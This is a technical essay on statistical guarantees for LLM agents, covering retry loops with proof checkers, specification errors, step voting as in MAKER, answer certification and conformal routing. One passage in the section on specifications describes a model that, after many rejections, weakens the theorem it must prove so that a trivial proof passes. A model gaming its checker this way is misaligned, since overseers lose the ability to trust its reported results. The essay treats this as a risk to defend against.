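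Using the average δ always underestimates the number of attempts, because 1/δ rises steeply as δ approaches zero and the hard tasks add more attempts than the easy ones save. The error is even worse for a step limit chosen from the average. According to the table, a limit of 17 should let 99% of runs finish at δ = 0.5. In the mixed case, nearly all the easy tasks but only 8% of the hard ones finish within 17 attempts, so about 54% finish overall.

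The developer could instead pool all the attempts. One easy and one hard task together need eight successes and take about 44.4 attempts, which gives a success rate of 0.18. At that rate, four successes again take about 22 attempts on average. This works only if the hard tasks run to the end, because leaving out unfinished runs makes the estimated rate too high.

The chance of success can also change within a task. It falls after each failure if the model keeps making the same mistake, and may rise if the checker gives useful feedback. The bound still holds in both cases if every attempt succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened before, because the expected number of attempts at each stage is then at most 1/δ. An average success rate doesn't show that every attempt meets this minimum.

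The pipeline also never returns to an earlier stage. In practice, a failure in the solver may show that the code from the first stage is wrong. If every failure restarted the run from the first stage, the model would need four successes in a row, which at δ = 0.5 takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 attempts on average instead of eight.

On some tasks δ is zero. If a program has a bug that violates its specification, no correct proof exists, so a sound checker rejects every attempt and the expected number of attempts is infinite. Even if only one task in a thousand is like this, the average over all tasks is infinite too. The always-wrong model has δ = 0 on every task, so the theorem about time fails the substitution test, although the guarantee about accepted results passes it.

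A limit on attempts makes the loop stop, but each impossible task still uses every allowed attempt. Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring the success rate and, when it drops below 0.3, clearing the model's context or changing how randomly it samples. That may help a model that is stuck, but it can't help when the task is impossible. The controller can't easily tell these cases apart, because a stage with δ = 0.1 still has a 4% chance of 30 failures in a row.

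### Guessing a ranking function

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, apply the retry policy to the problem of proving that a loop stops. One of their examples is a short C program in which x and y can start as any integers:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If y starts below zero, x grows at first. Starting from x = 1 and y = −2, x takes the values 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 and −2, and the loop stops after six passes.

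No ranking function of the form ax + by + c works here. Each pass through the loop lowers its value by ay − b, and if a is not zero, some y makes that amount zero or negative. If a is zero, b must be negative for the value to decrease, but then by + c is negative for large y, when the loop may still be running.

A two-phase proof using the pair (−y, x) works. While y is zero or less, −y falls by one on every pass. Once y is positive it stays positive, so x falls on every pass until the loop ends. Finding such a pair takes some insight, but checking it is routine, so a model can propose one and a program can verify it.

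Li and colleagues' tool, RAINFALL, inserts four placeholders into the program. The model fills them with extra variables that track the ranking function and with assertions about it. Three checks follow:

1. The original program must be unchanged. Otherwise a model could insert a line that sets x to zero and prove that the altered loop stops.
2. The assertions must cover everything a ranking function needs, including that it falls on every pass and has a lower bound.
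3. A symbolic verifier must prove that the assertions hold.

If a check fails, the tool describes the problem to the model and prompts it again. For example, if the model proposes x alone, the verifier can return the counterexample x = 1 and y = −2, from which x rises to 3. If the budget runs out before a proposal passes, the tool returns "Unknown".

RAINFALL with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found verified ranking functions for 333 of 358 C programs known to terminate, or 93.0%. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of a 2026 verification competition, found them for 86.9%, and the established symbolic tools AProVE and UAutomizer each found them for about 79%. RAINFALL combined with the symbolic part of PROTON 2.1 solved 346.

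RAINFALL returned no wrong proofs for the other 25 programs. With GPT-5.5 it proved more programs in less time, as one would expect if the model affects only the success rate. The success rate would be lower on ordinary code, where some loops run forever and the only right result for them is "Unknown".

The proofs also treat integers as unlimited, a common simplification in this field. A C integer has a largest value, and if x starts at that value and y starts at −1, the first subtraction overflows. Li and colleagues leave such cases to a separate check.

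Kamath (2024) had already used the general method with models of GPT-4's generation in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, under the name "guess-and-check". The difference by late 2026 was the size of the programs.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, that began with existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test calls a library's functions with huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It can only sample the possible inputs, since there are about 18 billion billion inputs of eight bytes alone. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into formal specifications, and Claude tried to prove that no input would make a test fail.

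Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

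The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions. No person could review that much text, but a sound checker makes human review of the proofs unnecessary. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

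The guarantee depends on a model of the computer. According to EconoTimes, its main assumptions are that each program is a single-threaded, self-contained binary for the RISC-V processor architecture, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so other functions in the same libraries may still have bugs. Where Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies to the patched code. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

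Proving properties of the compiled binary removes the large assumption that the compiler translated the source code correctly. However, the same source compiled for another processor needs another proof. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published end-to-end proof for a Linux process that runs a 64-bit x86 binary built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

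### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warned against reading too much into proofs that a model writes. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in the matter, but their argument is sound. A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions. The checker can't determine whether those definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem expresses what its users want.

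Tolmach and Klaus were responding to an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude translate a software kit for building agents into Lean, and the work led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They acknowledge that the bugs were real. But if a model reads a program and writes its own version in Lean, it may leave out an error path, and Lean will still accept a proof about that version.

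They cite a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the same research, descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

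A specification can also fail to express what people meant. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a sound checker will accept it. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The errors can be harder to see than this. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

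Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that such problems are common even in a benchmark. They audited CLEVER, which tests models on generating code with proofs in Lean, and judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of its 161 entries. A model that satisfied one of those specifications could get full marks for a program that did the wrong thing.

Retrying adds to the risk if the model can change the specification. After many rejections, weakening the theorem may be the easiest way to get a proof accepted. The always-wrong model could then state something trivial, prove it and pass. The controller should therefore load the specification from a place where the model can't write, as the code at the start of this section does, and compare the proved statement with it. If the model has to draft the specification, a person should approve the draft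 before the retries begin. Another model is a weaker safeguard. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. (Repeated attempts against a filter that sometimes accepts errors raise a further problem, which matters when several guarantees are combined.)

Anthropic's library proofs avoid part of this criticism. They are about the compiled binary rather than an LLM's paraphrase of the source, and the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude did not choose what to prove. The models of the processor and of Linux could still contain mistakes, so Anthropic has good reason to publish the trusted components and invite others to check them.

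Proving that code never crashes doesn't prove that its output is correct. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, and it would satisfy the specification unless an assertion in the test caught it. OpenNET reports that Claude proved more for one algorithm, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. This rules out wrong output as well as crashes. That kind of proof needs a precise standard, which most software lacks.

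## Voting on each step of a million-step task

Most of an agent's steps have no sound checker. For those steps, the controller can ask the model the same question several times and accept an answer once it has enough votes. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used voting in a system called MAKER, which completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and gives a formula for its chance of success.

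### One move per call

The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A short program can solve the puzzle, but the aim was to test how long a language model could follow a known procedure without a mistake. Earlier reasoning models, asked to write out all the moves at once, usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but soon failed completely as more were added.

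MAKER makes separate calls to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the position of every disk, the previous move and a short strategy. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not move the smallest disk. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which goes into the prompt for the next move.

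The controller decides each move by a race between answers:

```
votes = all zero
while True:
    reply = model(position, previous_move)
    if reply is too long or malformed: continue
    add one vote for (reply.move, reply.new_position)
    if one answer leads every other by k votes: return it
```

The controller discards replies that reach 750 tokens without finishing or have the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Replies with formatting errors also tended to contain confused reasoning, so discarding them worked better than repairing them.

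Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning. In a preliminary test, it got 0.22% of moves wrong, a rate that would produce about 2,300 errors over the whole task. They set k to 3 and completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The cost table in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives a projected cost of $3,500 for this setup. GPT-4.1 nano was a quarter of the price per token, but its 35.7% error rate would have required k = 29, raising the projected cost to about $41,900. The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini but would have cost $9,400.

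### The race as a gambler's ruin

Suppose that each vote on a step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because splitting the wrong votes among several answers would leave each with fewer. The right answer's lead starts at zero. With each vote, it rises by one with probability p and otherwise falls by one. Voting ends when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with k coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has none left.

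To find the chance that the right answer wins, pair each possible sequence of votes with its mirror image, in which right and wrong votes change places. With k = 3, the right answer wins after the votes right, right, wrong, right, right, which have probability p⁴(1 − p). The mirror image has probability (1 − p)⁴p, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely. In general, a winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The race ends with probability 1, so these are also the odds of the right answer winning, and

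P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The voting rule is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Here the hypotheses are that answer A is right and that answer B is right. Each vote for A multiplies the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the votes favour A, by p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides it by the same factor. Wald's test stops when the ratio reaches a fixed limit, which is when one answer leads by k. No test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average. The controller can apply the rule without knowing p, but the developer needs p to choose k.

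If p is 0.99 at every step, and errors on different steps are independent, the formula gives these results for 1,048,575 steps:

| Required lead k | Chance that a step fails | Expected failed steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

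Raising k by one makes a failure about 99 times less likely, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With 30 disks the puzzle takes more than a billion moves, and k = 5 would still give an 89% chance of success. At GPT-4.1 mini's measured error rate of 0.22%, the chance of success with 20 disks is less than 1% for k = 2 and 98.9% for k = 3. With k = 3, each step takes slightly more than three votes on average, or about 3.2 million votes in all.

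### Steps where the wrong answer is the favourite

The formula helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Separate calls with the same prompt are close to independent draws, but a prompt that leads the model to a wrong answer once will probably do so again.

Suppose that on one step in 10,000 the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The task then contains about 105 such steps, and raising k makes them more likely to fail. With k = 3, the right answer wins the vote on each such step with probability 23%, so about 81 of the 105 fail. With k = 10, the probability drops to 1.7% and about 103 fail. Even one such step would limit the chance of completing the task to 23% with k = 3. Yet these steps would raise the model's average error rate only from 0.22% to about 0.23%.

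Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recur on the same steps by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps. No step failed in both runs. If the 0.22% error rate had come from steps the model always gets wrong, about 22 steps would have failed both times, so the test rules that out. But it can't rule out a smaller number of steps that always fail. If there were one such step in 10,000, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 37% of the time. The result is consistent with a rate of up to three in 10,000, or about 315 steps in the full task.

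The full run showed that errors cluster on certain steps. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher, especially when the program repaired malformed replies instead of discarding them.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong replies the model read one list from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto that peg. When it wrote the new position, it sometimes put 13 at the start of that list and sometimes at the end. Because the controller compares both the move and the new position, it counted these as two different wrong answers and split the votes between them. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted them as one wrong answer with more votes. A few lines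 of code that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected both.

The formula fails the substitution test, as does the majority vote in the first section. The loop also needs a cap on votes, because it would never end if the model gave a different answer every time or only malformed ones.

### Errors that models share

Voting among different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models used to determine the outcomes of events people had bet on. If their errors were independent, three models with an accuracy of about 82% each would reach about 91% by majority vote. The actual gain was one percentage point, because the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

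Adding more models would not have solved this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right. If N voters are each right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The variance of the vote share shrinks towards zero as N grows if the voters are independent, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, the share varies more than it would with two independent voters, no matter how many voters are added.

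*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) overstates how much correlation a vote can tolerate. It splits tasks into steps, has several agents vote on each, and aims for at most 3.4 errors per million. Its proof assumes that with probability ρ all the agents have the same outcome, and that otherwise they err independently. The error rate of the vote is then at least ρ × p, where p is now the error rate of one agent. With p = 5%, the target requires ρ to be below about 0.00007. The paper's formula for the largest tolerable correlation, which it puts at about 0.99, actually gives 1 − ρ, the share of cases in which the agents must err independently.

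### Step voting on less regular tasks

Towers of Hanoi suits step voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and the model needs only the current position and the previous move to choose the next one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER as executing a known plan and leaves planning for later work. An agent repairing software, by contrast, has to work out the next step and which earlier findings matter to it. If the prompt leaves out a necessary fact, every vote is made without it.

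Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model itself splits the problem into smaller ones and further calls vote on the split. It solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to other tasks, because multiplication splits neatly into smaller problems of the same kind.

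Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player has to swap n red and n blue pieces in a row with one empty cell. The model again received the strategy and made one move per call. The table compares step voting that requires a lead of three with Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, both using OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves needed | Solved with step voting | Solved with LEAD |
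|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

Without voting, o4-mini solved the smallest of these puzzles 14% of the time. Voting raised this to only 76%, because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. If errors had been equally likely on every move, the error rate would have been about 1.4% per move, and voting should have raised the success rate above 99.9%. When n was 12 or more, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, typically because it dropped a letter when copying a long row of identical pieces.

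LEAD accepts a move if an initial set of answers is unanimous. If the answers disagree, the controller asks the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on the current move using these sequences. This helps because a model may get a hard move right when it comes partway through a sequence. At n = 13, LEAD used nearly five times as many tokens as step voting. It still accepts wrong answers when they are unanimous. With GPT-5.2 and 17 pieces of each colour, this was so common that Pushkin and Abbé increased the initial set from 17 answers to 70.

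Voting can also make results worse when actions are free-form. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested an agent that voted on each action it took on a website. On the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the agent completed 22.6% of tasks with one sample per action and only 15.1% with 20, probably because the model described the same action in different words, which split the votes for it. Splitting reduced the votes for wrong answers at step 10,241 of the Hanoi run, but it can equally reduce the votes for the right one. On a second benchmark, WebArena-Lite, going from 10 samples to 20 made almost no difference.

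Voting on the results of whole runs avoids matching individual actions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early mistake often led the runs to the same wrong answer. Agreement among the runs was more useful as a confidence score. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions.

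### Certifying the most common answer

MAKER's formula requires an estimate of p, which a developer usually doesn't have for a new question. If two answers are equally likely, voting until one leads by three votes still produces a winner. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows how to certify that an answer is the model's most common one without knowing p.

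The developer names a target answer and an error level ε before drawing the samples, which must be independent and come from one distribution. The theorem guarantees that if the target is not the single most common answer, the probability that the controller ever certifies it is at most ε. This holds even if the controller checks after every sample and can stop at any time, and even if nobody knows in advance which answers are possible.

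CITE combines three statistical checks, each of which may fail with probability ε/3:

1. The first check is an imaginary bet on the target against its closest rival. The bettor starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction λ each time. Every vote for the target multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and every vote for the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the target is no more common than the rival, the odds do not favour the bettor, and the chance of ever reaching 3/ε dollars is at most ε/3. For ε = 5% this means turning one dollar into 60. The full method averages over several values of λ.
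2. The second computes a lower limit on the probability of the target.
3. The third computes an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not appeared yet. After 100 samples with ε = 5%, this limit is about 6.6%.

The controller certifies the target when the bet has won enough and the lower limit from the second check is above the upper limit from the third. If no rival has appeared, the controller only compares the two limits.

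The theorem passes the substitution test only because it concerns which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, CITE will correctly certify that answer as the most common. The abstract of *CITE* calls this "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". The developer also can't use the same votes to choose the leading answer as the target and then certify it. A simple solution is to choose the target from a few initial samples and test it on new ones.

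Ota and colleagues tested CITE on emergency medicine questions, for which Qwen3-30B tends to repeat one answer. CITE certified at least 98% of the targets after about 12 samples on average. When they deliberately chose the second most common answer as the target, with ε = 5%, none of the methods they compared certified it more than 5.2% of the time on any combination of model and dataset, which is within sampling error of the limit. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so certification takes much longer when the gap is small. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified 54% of targets within 256 samples and 93% within 512.

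Using CITE on every move of the Hanoi task would take at least 26 votes per move, even if the votes were unanimous, because the developer would have to divide ε among 1,048,575 steps to keep the total chance of a false certificate below 5%. MAKER could use a lead of three votes because Meyerson and colleagues had estimated p beforehand, on a puzzle where the right move in every position is known.

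## Calibrated routing and a bound on the average error rate

A developer needs labelled tasks to measure how often a model's most common answer is wrong, because repeated votes can only show which answer is most common. With enough labelled tasks, the developer can choose a confidence threshold that limits the agent's future error rate, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The limit applies to the average across tasks and holds only while new tasks resemble the labelled ones.

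### A gate between a cheap model and an expensive one

Many companies send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. They usually tune the dividing line to get the best quality for their budget, with no guarantee about how often the cheap model fails. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), a workshop paper, adds such a guarantee. Its cheap model is Mixtral-8x7B and its expensive one is GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much per question. Both models are old, but the method works the same way for any pair.

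Before Mixtral or GPT-4 runs, a small statistical model called the gate computes a score from the text of the question. If the score is at least t, the controller sends the question to Mixtral; otherwise, it sends the question to GPT-4. A question sent to Mixtral counts as a failure only if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 would have got it right, because using GPT-4 would not have helped if both were wrong. The share of wrong answers that users receive can therefore be higher than the limit on this failure rate.

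Uddin and Bauer train the gate on 55% of their questions and choose the threshold t on a separate 15%, for which they know both models' results. As in Shen's procedure, they compute an upper limit on the true failure rate above each threshold, then choose the lowest threshold whose limit is below the target. If no threshold qualifies, every question goes to GPT-4.

### The exact binomial limit

The upper limit comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose n labelled tasks pass the threshold and k of them are failures. If the tasks are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at most k failures is

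Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

This chance shrinks as p grows. The upper limit is the value of p at which the chance equals δ, the risk of being misled that the developer will accept. If the true rate were higher than this limit, so few failures would appear with probability less than δ.

This gives the first section's limit of 17.6% for the customer-service agent. At that error rate, the chance of 90 or fewer errors in 600 answers is 5%. To certify an error rate of 10% with 600 answers, the agent could have made at most 47 errors.

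Suppose the developer adds a final check that defers any finished answer scoring below 0.97, and that 300 of the 600 answers pass, 20 of them wrong. The upper limit for 20 errors in 300 is about 9.6%, which is good enough. The price is another 300 deferrals, 230 of them answers that were right. (The check acts only on finished answers. A threshold that also decides when the agent retries changes the runs themselves, which makes the calculation harder.)

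### Results, and models that could not be routed

Uddin and Bauer tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They allowed a 10% chance that the true failure rate would exceed the target. For comparison, they tuned a threshold in the usual way, taking the lowest one that met the target on a sample, without allowing for chance.

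| Questions | Threshold | Target | Sent to Mixtral | Failure rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Calibrated | 30% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K | Tuned | 30% | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| MMLU | Calibrated | 20% | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU | Tuned | 20% | 92.6% | 19.6% |

The calibrated thresholds cut costs by 35% on GSM8K and 87% on MMLU. On GSM8K, only the tuned threshold missed its target, which is why Uddin and Bauer consider that comparison their key finding. This is weak evidence that tuning is worse, because the threshold missed by less than one standard error and the results come from a single random split of the data. The targets are also generous. If every GSM8K question had gone to Mixtral, the failure rate would have been 35.4%.

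Whether any threshold can work depends on the share of questions that are safe to route, π, and on the target, α. Some threshold must let safe questions through at least C times as often as unsafe ones, where

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

For Mixtral on GSM8K, π is 0.646 and α is 0.30, so C is 1.28. Uddin and Bauer consider routing with their kind of gate typically infeasible when C is above 2. By that test, six of the ten cheap models they examined could not be routed on GSM8K: Mistral 7B, Code Llama 34B, Zephyr 7B, Phi-2 and the two smaller Llama 2 models. The same six could not be routed on MMLU, nor could Llama 2 70B. The highest C was 10.92, for Code Llama on MMLU. These are predictions from the formula, since Uddin and Bauer ran the full procedure only for Mixtral.

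### A bad score costs deferrals, not validity

The calculation uses scores only to decide which tasks to count, so the limit would still hold if they ran from 3 to 7. If the scores are random, the error rate is about the same above every threshold. Unless the agent is already good enough without a threshold, normally none will pass and the controller will defer every task.

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, tested this on 35 datasets, using a simple decision tree as the surrogate for a much larger statistical model. In one setting, correcting the gate's probabilities cut their average calibration error from 0.184 to 0.060, but the share of cases routed fell slightly, from 44.6% to 42.1%. The gate's AUROC was only 0.58, so it would have to rank cases better to route more of them.

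When Uddin and colleagues set a target failure rate of 10%, the rate measured on test data exceeded it in 7 of the 34 cases that had a usable threshold. That is 21% of cases, about twice the 10% they had allowed. Part of the excess may be noise in the test data. The guarantee also covers every attempt to find a threshold, including those that route nothing and so always meet the target. Across all 210 attempts (35 datasets with six definitions of failure each), the 7 failures are about 3%.

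A procedure that tests one threshold at 95% confidence wrongly certifies at most 5% of the companies that use it, but more than 5% of the certificates it issues can be wrong. Suppose 100 companies use it, and all their agents have error rates just above the limit. About five will pass by luck, and all five certificates will be wrong.

### Labels needed for rare errors

Certifying a very low error rate takes many labelled tasks, even if the agent makes no errors on them. If the true rate is α, the chance of n tasks in a row without an error is (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

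n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

For a limit of 1% this gives 299 tasks, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995. If the agent makes one error, the 1% limit requires 473 tasks. Only tasks on which the agent acts count, so an agent that acts on 60% of its tasks needs about 500 labelled tasks to get 299 that count.

The agent must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% will complete 299 tasks without an error only 22% of the time.

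### Trying several thresholds

If a developer tests many thresholds on the same data and keeps one that passes, a bad threshold is more likely to get through by chance. When each test has up to a δ chance of passing a bad threshold, the chance that at least one passes in m independent tests can reach 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. With δ at 5%, twenty tests give a chance of up to 64%. Tests on overlapping groups of tasks are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

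*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two remedies. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each test may wrongly pass a threshold at most 0.5% of the time. The upper limit for 20 errors in 300 then rises from 9.6% to about 11.3%, so the threshold of 0.97 no longer passes.

The other remedy, fixed-sequence testing, avoids this drawback. The developer starts with the highest threshold, which should be the safest, and lowers it step by step until one fails. Each test can use the full 5%, because the procedure accepts a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by luck. If 0.99 and 0.98 pass, then 0.97 passes too, with its limit of 9.6%. For a limit of 10%, the first group needs at least 29 tasks to pass.

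Uddin and Bauer search in the other direction, from the lowest threshold up, and continue past failures until a threshold passes. Uddin and colleagues justify this search as fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Uddin and Bauer rely instead on the failure rate falling as the threshold rises, which held for more than 99% of steps in their data.

That condition is not enough. Suppose the scores are useless and every answer has a chance of error just above 10%. At 95% confidence, a limit of 10% passes if the 29 highest-scoring answers contain no errors, the top 46 contain at most one, or the top 61 contain at most two. Each of these happens less than 5% of the time, but at least one happens about 9% of the time. The error rate is the same at every threshold, so it never rises, yet the search still fails too often. Nobody has measured how much this affected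 the published results. A developer can avoid the problem by searching downwards, which Uddin and Bauer mention as the stricter option.

### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction uses labelled tasks to build the sets of candidate answers described in the first section, rather than to accept or reject a single answer.

Suppose the customer-service agent scores several candidate answers to each question, giving higher scores to likelier answers, and the developer has 99 past questions with known answers. For each question, the developer computes one minus the score of the right answer. The developer sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.80, the set for a new question contains every candidate that scores at least 0.20. If the candidates score 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03, the set contains the first two.

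If the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, and the right answer is then in the set. In general, with n past tasks and an allowed miss rate of α, the developer takes the k-th smallest number, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If k is larger than n, the labels are too few. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine past tasks, and a 99% guarantee needs 99. The scores can again be as bad as they like. Bad scores only make the sets larger.

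Statisticians call this 90% coverage, but an agent with 90% coverage can still be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts. Suppose the agent acts only when the set contains a single answer, which happens on half the tasks, and 16% of those answers are wrong. On the other half, the sets are larger and miss the right answer only 4% of the time. The average miss rate is (16% + 4%)/2 = 10%, but the error rate when the agent acts is 16%. The guarantee does limit the wrong-action rate, the share of all tasks on which the agent acts wrongly, to 10%, because every wrong action is also a miss. In this example, that rate is 8%.

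Uddin and colleagues observed this when they tested a rule that routed a case if a conformal upper limit on the loss of quality was low enough. With a target of 20%, the failure rate among routed cases exceeded the target in 57 of 102 settings. With a more flexible prediction model, it did so more often, in 128 of 177 settings, which they attribute to more aggressive routing of cases where the model was overconfident.

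Some newer methods bound the error rate among accepted answers directly, as an average over calibration sets. *LEC* (2025) turns the bound into a running total. With a limit of 10%, each accepted error adds 0.9 and each accepted right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one error. The error rate is within the limit if the expected total is at most zero. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accepting more answers can raise or lower this total, whereas standard conformal methods need a loss that moves in only one direction, so its method adds a safety margin. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), *LEC* is less conservative than methods based on upper confidence limits, such as the binomial one. However, a team gets no assurance about its own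 calibration set, because the bound is an average over such sets.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) believe their paper *Robots That Ask For Help* was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with a language model. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible actions, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and scores the options using the model's token probabilities. If the conformal set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

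They used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also wanted the guarantee to hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. With 400 examples, this means setting the threshold for about 89% coverage to be sure of at least 85%.

In the kitchen tests, with a target of 85%, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help on 67% of tasks. When it never asked, its plan was right only 62% of the time. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options listed. With that model, the robot still had the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help on 86% of tasks.

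The guarantee covers the robot and its helper together, and it assumes that the helper always answers faithfully. It does not limit the robot's error rate when it acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone on 33% of tasks and 13% of all plans were wrong, so as many as 39% of the plans it acted on alone could have been wrong. The theorem also assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan, but in practice it sometimes failed to, and it completed only 76% of the tasks.

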